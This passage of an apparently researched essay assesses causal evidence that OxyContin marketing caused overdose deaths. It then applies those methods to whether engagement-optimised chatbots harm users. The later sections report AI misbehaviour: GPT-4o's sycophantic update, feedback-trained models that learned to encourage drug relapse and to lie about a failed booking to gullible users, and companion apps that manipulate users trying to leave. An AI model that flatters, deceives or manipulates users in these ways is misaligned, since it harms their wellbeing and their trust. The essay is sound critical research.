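To account for the difference in size, Alpert and colleagues compared California, Texas, New York and Illinois with the four largest other states (Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan), and the estimated effect grew. The effect also held when they compared only the 175 counties at the centre of the biggest metropolitan areas. The estimate grew again when they limited the comparison group to states that had other kinds of prescription monitoring in 1996, which might have been equally alert to opioid misuse.

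There were only five triplicate states, and more years of death records don't add to that number. With so few states in one group, ordinary measures of statistical uncertainty make an estimate look too precise. Alpert and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap designed for small groups, which simulates alternative data by randomly rescaling each state's unexplained variation while keeping each state's years together. The effect was still statistically significant in each of the three periods.

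They also ran a permutation test, in which they pretended that five of the other states had had triplicate programmes, estimated the effect again, and repeated this with different sets of five. None of these estimates was as large as the real one. There are more than 1.2 million ways to choose five states from the other 45, and no set had deaths growing as slowly as the real five did in all three periods. For 1991 to 1995, before OxyContin, the real five were in the middle of the range. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. The test doesn't exclude some later event that happened to protect these five states, though any such event would also have had to leave hydrocodone use unchanged.

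### Separating the marketing from the forms

The case that OxyContin caused additional deaths is therefore strong. It is harder to show that marketing caused them, because the forms discouraged doctors from prescribing the drug whether or not a sales representative visited them. The comparison with hydrocodone doesn't separate the effect of the forms from the effect of marketing, since hydrocodone was subject to neither the forms nor Purdue's marketing.

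Alpert and colleagues had no state-level figures for Purdue's early marketing spending, so they couldn't directly check whether Purdue had followed its focus-group advice. Their closest evidence was a federal database of drug companies' payments to doctors, including meals, travel and gifts. Between 2013 and 2016, Purdue's OxyContin payments per person were 44 to 71 percent higher in non-triplicate states than in triplicate states. This fits the argument, but the payments were made at least 17 years after the drug's launch.

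Indiana and Michigan provide a better test of whether years of filling in forms made doctors permanently cautious. Both states dropped their triplicate programmes in 1994, and in 1995 their doctors still prescribed about as little oxycodone as doctors in the five triplicate states. If that caution had lasted, overdose deaths should have risen less in these two states than in states that had never had the forms. Instead, they rose almost exactly as they did in those states. Alpert and colleagues also compared the triplicate states with the five other states where doctors had prescribed the least oxycodone before 1996, and again found a large gap.

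These comparisons are evidence against a lasting culture of caution as the explanation. They don't separate the effect of the forms from the effect of the marketing during the launch, because the five triplicate states still required the forms then. The forms might have kept OxyContin prescribing low in the late 1990s even if Purdue had sent as many representatives to those states as it sent elsewhere.

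The years after the states dropped the forms are more informative. All five had done so by 2004, and prescriptions should then have jumped if the forms alone had been holding them down. Medicaid records show no jump. Alpert and colleagues attribute this to Purdue sending its representatives to the doctors who already prescribed the most. Few of those doctors were in the triplicate states, so these states continued to receive less marketing. But by then doctors also knew more about OxyContin abuse, and Purdue could no longer use the misleading statement on the original label, so even heavy marketing might have achieved less. The forms and the lighter marketing probably reinforced each other, because the forms made doctors reluctant to prescribe the drug and therefore poor sales targets.

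Purdue clearly thought triplicate prescription forms were costing it sales. Its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a programme to "impact the regulatory environment for opioid prescribing in triplicate states".

### Kaestner's critique

The most direct published challenge is *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined* (2023), in which the economist Robert Kaestner argues that conceptual and empirical problems make the study's evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. He accepts that the drug's introduction and marketing account for some of the increase in opioid deaths, but "only as part of the broad increase in all prescription opioids" between 1991 and 2012. He mainly disputes the study's largest claim, that OxyContin's introduction explains 79 percent of the rise in the overdose death rate since 1996.

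Opioid prescriptions rose from roughly 75 million a year in 1992 to 220 million in 2011 (Kaestner 2020, *Mortality and Socioeconomic Consequences of Prescription Opioids*). The increase began before OxyContin went on sale, and OxyContin never accounted for most of it. Doctors wrote about 7.2 million OxyContin prescriptions in 2001, less than a tenth of even the 1992 total for all opioids. A reader could fairly ask how such a small share of prescriptions could explain four fifths of the rise in deaths.

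The number of prescriptions is a poor measure of the amount of drug prescribed. *A Manufactured Tragedy* (Arteaga and Barone, 2023) reports that Percocet, the most common oxycodone product before 1996, usually contained 2.5 milligrams of oxycodone per tablet. A common OxyContin tablet contained 40 milligrams, 16 times as much, and anyone could crush it. OxyContin's arrival also seems to have increased the use of other drugs. Before 1996, Medicaid prescriptions for other oxycodone products followed similar trends in states with and without triplicate forms, but they then rose in the states without them. Alpert and colleagues think Purdue's marketing made doctors more willing to prescribe strong opioids in general. If they are right, the marketing caused some of the broad increase in prescribing, and counting that increase as a separate cause would understate Purdue's role.

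The broad increase in prescribing also affected the triplicate states, where people received as much hydrocodone as people elsewhere. A difference-in-differences estimate removes whatever both groups of states had in common, so the broad increase can't by itself explain why deaths grew so much faster in the other states.

Kaestner's doubts are more persuasive against the 79 percent than against the 34 percent. The lower figure comes from comparing observed conditions in states with and without triplicate forms. The higher figure is an estimate for a country with no OxyContin at all. Alpert and colleagues had to extrapolate to get it, because even the triplicate states had some OxyContin, and they call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The two percentages also measure different things, since 34 percent is a share of all overdose deaths in the states without the forms and 79 percent is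 a share of the national rise in overdose deaths.

In earlier work, Kaestner and Engy Ziedan found that state rules on prescribing and on "pill mill" clinics had reduced sales of prescription opioids without a statistically significant effect on deaths, according to the brief Kaestner wrote for the Cato Institute. For young men, they estimated that deaths fell by about 25 percent, but even this was not statistically significant. Because their method couldn't distinguish a fall that large from chance, the result provides little evidence that the rules had no effect. The rules also came after many people had become dependent, when less prescribing could push them towards heroin, so the finding doesn't show that preventing the early prescriptions would have failed to reduce deaths.

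Econ Journal Watch (2023), which published the critique, noted that it had allowed very little time for a reply and invited one for a later issue. None appears to have followed. Powell, who co-wrote the criticized study, has continued to use its design. His *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* (2025) extended it to deaths up to 2020 without citing Kaestner. He found that greater exposure to OxyContin's launch increased overdose deaths across demographic groups, most of all among people who had never attended college. Before fentanyl spread, the gap in deaths between people with and without a college education hardly grew in the triplicate states. Powell allows that economic hardship may have made some groups more vulnerable to the new supply. If so, despair and marketing could both have mattered, with marketing doing the most damage where people were already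 struggling.

The dispute could also matter in court. An earlier draft, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2019), carries an exhibit number from San Francisco's lawsuit against Purdue and other companies.

### Areas where Purdue already sold cancer drugs

Carolina Arteaga and Victoria Barone used Purdue's court records to find a different source of variation. Before OxyContin, Purdue's main opioid was MS Contin, a morphine tablet used for cancer pain. Its patent was due to expire in 1996. In its launch plan for OxyContin, Purdue prioritized moving these patients to the new drug before cheaper copies of MS Contin arrived. Purdue then planned to expand from cancer pain to the much larger market for other pain, starting in the same areas.

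A person with back pain was therefore more likely to receive OxyContin if many people nearby had cancer. In *Republican Support and Economic Hardship*, Arteaga and Barone (2025) use the 1996 cancer death rate as a substitute for the early marketing, which they couldn't observe either. They divide the country into 720 commuting zones, groups of counties that share a local economy, and test whether zones with higher cancer death rates in 1996 later had more opioid prescriptions and overdoses.

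By 2012, doctors prescribed 0.97 more opioid doses per person in zones where the cancer death rate had been one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher. That increase equaled 65 percent of the average before the epidemic. Deaths from prescription opioids were higher by 61 percent of their earlier average, and by 2017 deaths from all drugs, including heroin and fentanyl, were higher by 46 percent of theirs. In the 2023 version of their work, Arteaga and Barone compared zones near the top and bottom of the range for cancer deaths. The difference in opioid supply equaled 64 percent of the growth in prescription opioids between 1999 and 2018.

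The obvious objection is that places with a lot of cancer are older and less healthy, and might have had more overdoses anyway. Several results count against it:

- Before 1996, the cancer death rate did not predict any difference in how overdose deaths or other outcomes were changing.
- Cancer deaths in 1976 did not predict overdose deaths between 1982 and 1994, so cancer rates don't seem to foreshadow drug deaths when nobody is marketing a new opioid.
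- Death rates from unrelated causes such as strokes did not predict later opioid prescribing.
- The additional overdose deaths were mostly among young and middle-aged adults, with no significant effect on people aged 55 and over. If poor health in older populations were the explanation, older people should have been affected most.

The estimates also held after Arteaga and Barone allowed for competition from Chinese imports, the use of industrial robots, the decline of trade unions and two recessions.

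Comparing zones within the same state is an important advantage over the triplicate design, because a difference in state law can't explain the result. But cancer deaths are an indirect measure of marketing. Doctors who treated many cancer patients may have been more comfortable with strong opioids and more willing to try a new one, even without a visit from Purdue. Competitors also copied Purdue's marketing, so the estimates cover the promotion of prescription opioids generally, not only of OxyContin.

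The two research teams doubt parts of each other's evidence. Arteaga and Barone suspect that drug companies used the word "triplicate" more loosely than Alpert and colleagues do, and one Purdue document does refer to nine triplicate states instead of five. Alpert and colleagues reply that whoever wrote the document may have been counting every state with paper forms. If Purdue also avoided those other states, the estimates by Alpert and colleagues would be too low, because some of the supposedly exposed states would have received less marketing. Powell sees little evidence that pursuing MS Contin prescribers created notable geographic differences.

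The two studies still reach the same main conclusion from largely separate comparisons. A hidden factor could explain away both results, but this is unlikely because it would have to have started around 1996, spared five particular states, and followed the local pattern of cancer deaths within states.

### Payments to doctors

Later studies can measure marketing directly, because companies have had to report their payments to doctors since August 2013. Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality*, counted 434,754 opioid-related payments from then through the end of 2015, excluding research funding. The payments averaged about $91 and totalled $39.7 million, and they went to 67,507 physicians in 2,208 counties.

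The researchers compared each county's marketing with its overdose deaths a year later, after adjusting for age, sex, race, education, income, poverty, unemployment, inequality and whether the county was urban. Deaths were 18 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in the number of payments per person, 12 percent higher for the number of doctors paid, and 9 percent higher for the dollar value. The number of payments was more strongly linked to deaths than their size, which would make sense if a payment mainly marks a time when a sales representative talked to a doctor. Counties with more marketing also had more opioid prescriptions, which accounted for part of the link with deaths.

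These are associations between counties, and drug companies did not choose counties at random. For example, a clinic might have written enormous numbers of opioid prescriptions in 2012. Sales representatives would have noticed the clinic in their data and bought lunch for its doctors in 2014, and some of its patients would have died in 2015. The clinic would have caused both the marketing and the deaths, even though the marketing came before the deaths. Measuring deaths a year after the marketing helps only if high prescribing is short-lived, which it usually isn't.

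The study also counted any overdose death coded as involving synthetic opioids as a prescription opioid death, but that code includes illegal fentanyl, which was spreading quickly by 2014. Buying a doctor lunch is unlikely to explain a death from illegal fentanyl a year later. The Northeast had both the most marketing per person and the highest death rate of any region, and the study did not adjust for region, so some of the association may reflect where fentanyl arrived first. Hadland and colleagues called their analyses preliminary, which seems right.

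A better design follows the same doctor over time. The basic equation is:

P(d,t) = α(d) + γ(t) + β × M(d,t) + ε(d,t)

Here P(d,t) is how much of a drug doctor d prescribes in month t, and M(d,t) is 1 once the doctor has received a payment from the drug's maker. The term α(d) removes the doctor's usual level of prescribing, so payments don't look effective just because they went to doctors who always prescribe heavily. The remaining danger is that a representative might pay a doctor just as the doctor was about to prescribe more anyway, in which case prescribing would probably start to rise before the payment.

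Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller used this kind of comparison for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Their 2021 study found that doctors prescribed more of a drug in the months after its maker paid them, with no sign that prescribing had risen before the payment. Leila Agha and Dan Zeltzer studied payments for blood-thinning drugs and found that the effect spread to other doctors who shared patients with the paid ones. Comparing paid with unpaid doctors can therefore understate the effect of marketing. These results are about drugs in general, so they make it more believable that Purdue's visits worked but don't measure how well they worked for OxyContin.

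In 2019, Thuy Nguyen, David Bradford and Kosali Simon studied the reverse effect, how restrictions on prescribing change marketing. They found that opioid promotion changed in response to state laws requiring doctors to check a patient's record in a state database before prescribing an opioid. Alpert and colleagues cite this finding to support their claim that Purdue avoided triplicate states. It also suggests that rules aimed at a product's users, in this case doctors, can change how a company spends its marketing budget.

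Together, the studies give good evidence on whether promotion increased prescribing but a less precise estimate of how many people died as a result. The 34 percent estimate is the best available figure for the effect of greater OxyContin exposure on deaths in the other states. Nobody has separated the effect of the sales visits from the effects of the drug's strength and how easily people could crush it.

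### Chatbot releases that researchers could study

A study of chatbots would also have difficulty separating the effects of the product from the effects of efforts to make people use it more. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. Comparing Italy with its neighbours might show what happens when people lose a chatbot, but not whether designing for engagement makes a chatbot worse. To find that out, researchers need to compare groups of people who have the same chatbot with and without a particular feature, such as a memory of earlier conversations, prompts to continue or advertisements.

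The closest equivalent to the triplicate forms would be a law that existed before the feature and was written for another purpose. Illinois passed a strict law on biometric data in 2008, and some technology companies have since withheld face-recognition features there. If a companion app withheld a feature in Illinois because the law covers reading users' faces or voices, researchers could compare Illinois with other states before and after the feature appeared elsewhere. One state would be an even smaller comparison group than the five triplicate states, so permutation tests would be essential.

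Companies also release features in some countries before others. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, but at first left out the European Union, the UK and Switzerland. A delay caused by privacy law is more useful to researchers than one caused by weak demand, because places where few people want a feature probably differ in other ways. Researchers would also need to show that the outcome they chose, such as loneliness or sleep, had followed similar trends in both places before the release. A delay of a few months may be too short for harm to develop.

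Even when a company releases a product everywhere on the same day, differences in people's earlier habits can help researchers estimate its effects. If the company adds a chatbot to a messaging app, places where more people already used the app will be more exposed to the chatbot, much as areas with more cancer patients were more exposed to OxyContin. Researchers could then repeat Arteaga and Barone's checks, such as testing whether the app's earlier popularity predicted changes in mental health before the chatbot was added.

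Researchers could also compare Character.AI users just below and just above 18 after the company banned open-ended chat for under-18s. Many people leave school or move out around that age, which could also affect the results, but researchers could subtract the difference between the same ages in earlier years, when both groups had access. Teenagers who lied about their age would make any effect look smaller. Comparing people who see advertisements on a free plan with subscribers who don't would be much weaker evidence, because people choose whether to pay.

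Random assignment would be better than any of these, and companies already use it in A/B tests. Outsiders could learn a lot from such tests if companies measured harm in them and released the results.

Even a good comparison may fail to detect harm concentrated in a few people. Suppose 5 percent of teenagers in a state use a companion app heavily, and heavy use raises their risk of going to hospital for self-harm by 20 percent. The state's overall rate would rise by only 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent. An earlier draft of *A Manufactured Tragedy* (Arteaga and Barone, 2022) cites simulations by Griffin and colleagues in which many common methods had less than a 10 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent change in opioid deaths from state data. A 1 percent change would be almost impossible to detect. OxyContin's effect showed up in state death rates because the drug multiplied the risk of death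 for the people who misused it. Studies of chatbots would probably need to link each person's use to their health records or survey answers, with their consent.

Researchers would also need to keep measuring for years. In 1997, the year after OxyContin's launch, the estimated effect was 0.28 deaths per 100,000 people, too small to distinguish from chance on its own. By 2017 it was 40 times as large. An economist comparing the states in 1998 would probably have found no measurable effect.

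## Whether pursuing engagement makes chatbots encourage harmful use

Nobody has records for chatbots like the state death rates for opioids, so the evidence that engagement targets harm users has to be assessed one step at a time. For the targets to cause harm, companies would have to choose models or features by how much people use them, those choices would have to change what the chatbots do, and the changes would have to leave some users worse off. The evidence is considerably better for the first two steps than for the third.

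### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released and withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains a model by scoring its answers on several weighted reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

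Automated tests of the new model looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. A small A/B test also went well, as measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update rather than hold it back on those impressions alone, because the users in the test had liked it.

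OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. In its first public statement, which a user posted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

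Seven months later, the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reprinted as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they give different impressions of what the company knew, and the Slack messages would settle which is right.

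OpenAI gave more weight to a good A/B test result than to a warning from people whose job was to notice such problems. It is less certain how much of the sycophancy the thumbs-up signal caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked, which fits the company's account. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it published no comparison of the model with and without the new signal.

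OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks to help train the model and return visits to help choose among finished versions.

OpenAI reversed its decision in days, while Purdue's representatives kept visiting the Nevada doctor for years after the first complaint. But the reversal was only partial, because OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than older versions at mathematics, science and coding.

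### Retention at OpenAI and Chai

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues asked why it would matter. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of an update's success. In October 2025, after the less flattering GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo whose goals included 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year.

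The company set that engagement target just after a safety improvement had made the product less appealing to some people. But a team can also reach such a target by improving search or coding. The reporting doesn't show whether anyone's pay or promotion depended on the number. Demand for the older style persisted. Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, the few users who still chose it each day numbered roughly 100,000, according to an estimate in Fortune (2026).

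The companion app Chai has described its selection for engagement more openly than any other company. In Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, its researchers call engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. They took millions of past replies and labelled each by whether the user had carried on talking afterwards. A small reward model learned from these labels to estimate, for any new reply r,

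R(r) = P(the user continues | r and the conversation so far)

The chatbot then drafted four replies to every message, and the app sent the one with the highest R. In A/B tests this method made conversations up to 70 percent longer. Chai also followed groups of new users for 30 days to compare reward models that predicted different things:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
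|---|---|---|
| The user continues talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All changes are relative to a chatbot without a reward model, and the retention figures have a margin of about 4.5 points. Asking for a different reply is a sign that the first one was poor. Avoiding poor replies raised retention twice as much as prolonging the conversation did, but barely changed conversation length. This supports OpenAI's view that people often return because a product is good. It also shows that "engagement" can refer to targets that lead a chatbot to behave differently. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the users who stayed were better or worse off.

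### What happens when a model learns from users' approval

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct published test of how training on users' reactions changes a chatbot. Users of the Meta AI assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues write that Meta chose hearts as a training signal partly because they predicted retention. New users who hearted a 10-percentage-point higher share of replies on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

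The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict hearts. They trained three versions of a Llama chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to this prediction, then randomly assigned users to the versions. Each version answered at least a million messages.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
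|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell. The paper's introduction says hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent drop in helpfulness. Part of the problem was that users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model gave even appropriate ones lower scores. The trained versions became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

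Training a chatbot on user approval can make it talk less, which goes against the engagement argument. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the most heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Users had tended to give hearts to messages that closed a conversation warmly, so the model learned to close conversations. Han and colleagues hope to train on retention and engagement in future, among other signals, but they found long-term signals much harder to predict from a single reply.

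This is strong evidence that the choice of signal changes a chatbot's behaviour, because it comes from a randomised experiment on real people. But the helpfulness and safety scores came from other models, and Meta did not ask users how they were doing.

Earlier work had shown that such training could, in principle, have much worse results. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs again, and rated encouragement highly. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but failed with an error the user couldn't see. Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to encourage the drug use and to lie about the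 booking.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated patients gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice to those patients and behaved well with the rest. Some arithmetic shows why so small a minority was enough. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gullible user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l. A model that can't tell users apart gains from the harmful reply only if

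0.02 × g > 0.98 × l

so g has to be more than 49 times l. A model that can recognise gullible users gains from any g above zero, because it can give everyone else a different reply. The size of the minority then hardly matters. What matters is how much the chatbot can infer about each person, and stored memories could help it do so. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

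Safeguards worked poorly in these simulations. Adding standard safety examples made little difference, even when they were three quarters of the training data. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of travelling. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change in the manipulative models. However, Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, so the experiments show what a model can learn from people who reward harm, but not how many real users reward it.

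Another simulation used engagement itself as the goal. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models competed for a simulated social media audience. A 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more promotion of harmful behaviour, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The figures don't carry over to chatbots, because posts for a crowd differ from private conversation, but they show that a small gain in engagement can accompany a much larger change in content.

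### Why people reward flattery

The simulations depend on users who prefer answers that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real people have this preference. The study first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. For general requests for advice, the models did so 47 percent more often than human advisers. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The forum had blamed the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them on average.

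In the main experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers made one version sycophantic about as often as commercial models are, and another version not sycophantic. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the other. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by half a point, or about 10 percent. They rated the chatbot's answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

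This experiment comes closest to showing that one trait can raise both a commercial measure and a harm, and part of the harm would fall on the other person in the quarrel. However, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after a single conversation. They also heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. A companion experiment avoided that second problem by giving 804 people written disputes in which most human readers had blamed the person in question, and the effects were larger.

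*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found similar evidence in actual use. It examined Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might be weakening people's control over their own lives in ways they would regret. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes chose the disempowering reply. Only some users rate conversations, and some of those who do may want to hand over a decision. But a company that trained on these ratings would reward the model for such conversations.

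Training a chatbot to be warmer can make it less accurate, even when engagement isn't the goal. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for a warmer style raised models' error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. So a company could choose a friendly tone for good reasons and still make its chatbot more sycophantic.

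These other routes to sycophancy make it hard to say how much of it comes from pursuing engagement. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most of the evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy is observational. Researchers often can't tell whether the learned reward, the training method or both together caused the change. Meta's experiment is unusual because its three versions differed in only one weight.

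### Companion apps that answer a goodbye with pressure to stay

The moment when a user leaves is an obvious place to look for tactics that keep people on an app longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They did in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and in 23.2 percent of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half.

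The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 farewells on each. They used GPT-4o to simulate users. It exchanged four messages with the companion, followed by a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
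| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37 percent excluding Flourish. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the chatbot would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss by leaving, and role-playing a refusal to let the user go.

To see whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,178 US adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie and then say goodbye, and excluded 17 who failed a comprehension question. The software chose Jessie's reply to the goodbye at random. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper reports that messages increased by up to 14 times, although these averages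 give a ratio of nearly 16. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain one. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

Eighty extra seconds is a small harm, and the participants had only just met Jessie. The study is better evidence on the second step of the argument, whether companies' choices produce the behaviour, but that evidence is incomplete. Chai, which had published its method for selecting replies that keep users talking, had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that manipulated users. Its system may have changed since 2023. Some companions may also try to stop users leaving because someone wrote them as jealous lovers, or because the underlying model learned from fiction in which people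 beg each other to stay. Flourish had no advertisements or paid extras and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a social purpose. Its manipulation rate of zero shows that companion apps can avoid the behaviour, but one app isn't enough to show that the business model was the reason.

In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. A company measuring minutes per session would keep these tactics, but one measuring monthly retention might remove them. Hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say extended conversations the most and drew negative reactions from only 4 percent of those who kept talking, so it is the tactic companies are most likely to keep under either measure.

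### The four-week ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large randomised trial of chatbot use and wellbeing, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

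The best-known result is the link between longer daily use and worse outcomes such as loneliness. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy or light use. The questions they registered in advance, which appear in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about voice and topic. Participants chose how long to talk, and their reasons may explain the result. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also be lonelier in the fourth. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not account for events during the month. Participants also used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest figure was 28, while the people in the New York Times' accounts of mental health crises used it for many hours a day.

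The results from the randomized part of the trial are somewhat more favorable to engagement-driven design. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. After adjustment for time spent, both voice groups ended the month less lonely and less dependent than the text group. This advantage shrank or disappeared among people who used voice a lot, particularly the neutral voice. But the voice affected how long people talked, so the adjustment removes any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people longer, which is the harm in question.

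Loneliness fell slightly on average across the whole trial, and so did time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change.

### Trials that found benefits

Some controlled experiments have found that companions reduce loneliness or improve wellbeing. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session, and less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. The comparison group improved too, perhaps because daily questions from researchers felt like attention. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several more trials. In one, a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another, a wellness companion improved students' wellbeing over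 six weeks compared with students who didn't get the app. In a third, texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

The benefits are believable, and anyone who proposes to restrict companions should take them into account. But these trials compared a chatbot with something else, so they don't show whether pursuing engagement makes chatbots encourage harmful use. Similarly, the fact that OxyContin relieved pain didn't settle whether Purdue's marketing did harm. To isolate the effect of pursuing engagement, researchers would need to compare a chatbot tuned for engagement with the same chatbot without the tuning.

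The long-term effects may also differ from the immediate ones. *Living with AI Companions* reports a link between sustained use and lower wellbeing, which hints at this, though the finding doesn't come from a trial.

### A trial that varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship

The study that comes closest to the right comparison is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, v, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through humour, claimed feelings and personal disclosures. They then shifted the model's internal state h along it:

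h′ = h + λ × v

With λ at −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it was intensely friendly. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings and had them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the distant ones. Preference training usually relies on ratings of single exchanges, so it would overstate how much users will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run.

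By contrast, attachment was higher among people given relationship-seeking versions. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with addiction. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, and one for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. However, they measured wanting by sadness at the end of assigned conversations, which is very different from compulsive use.

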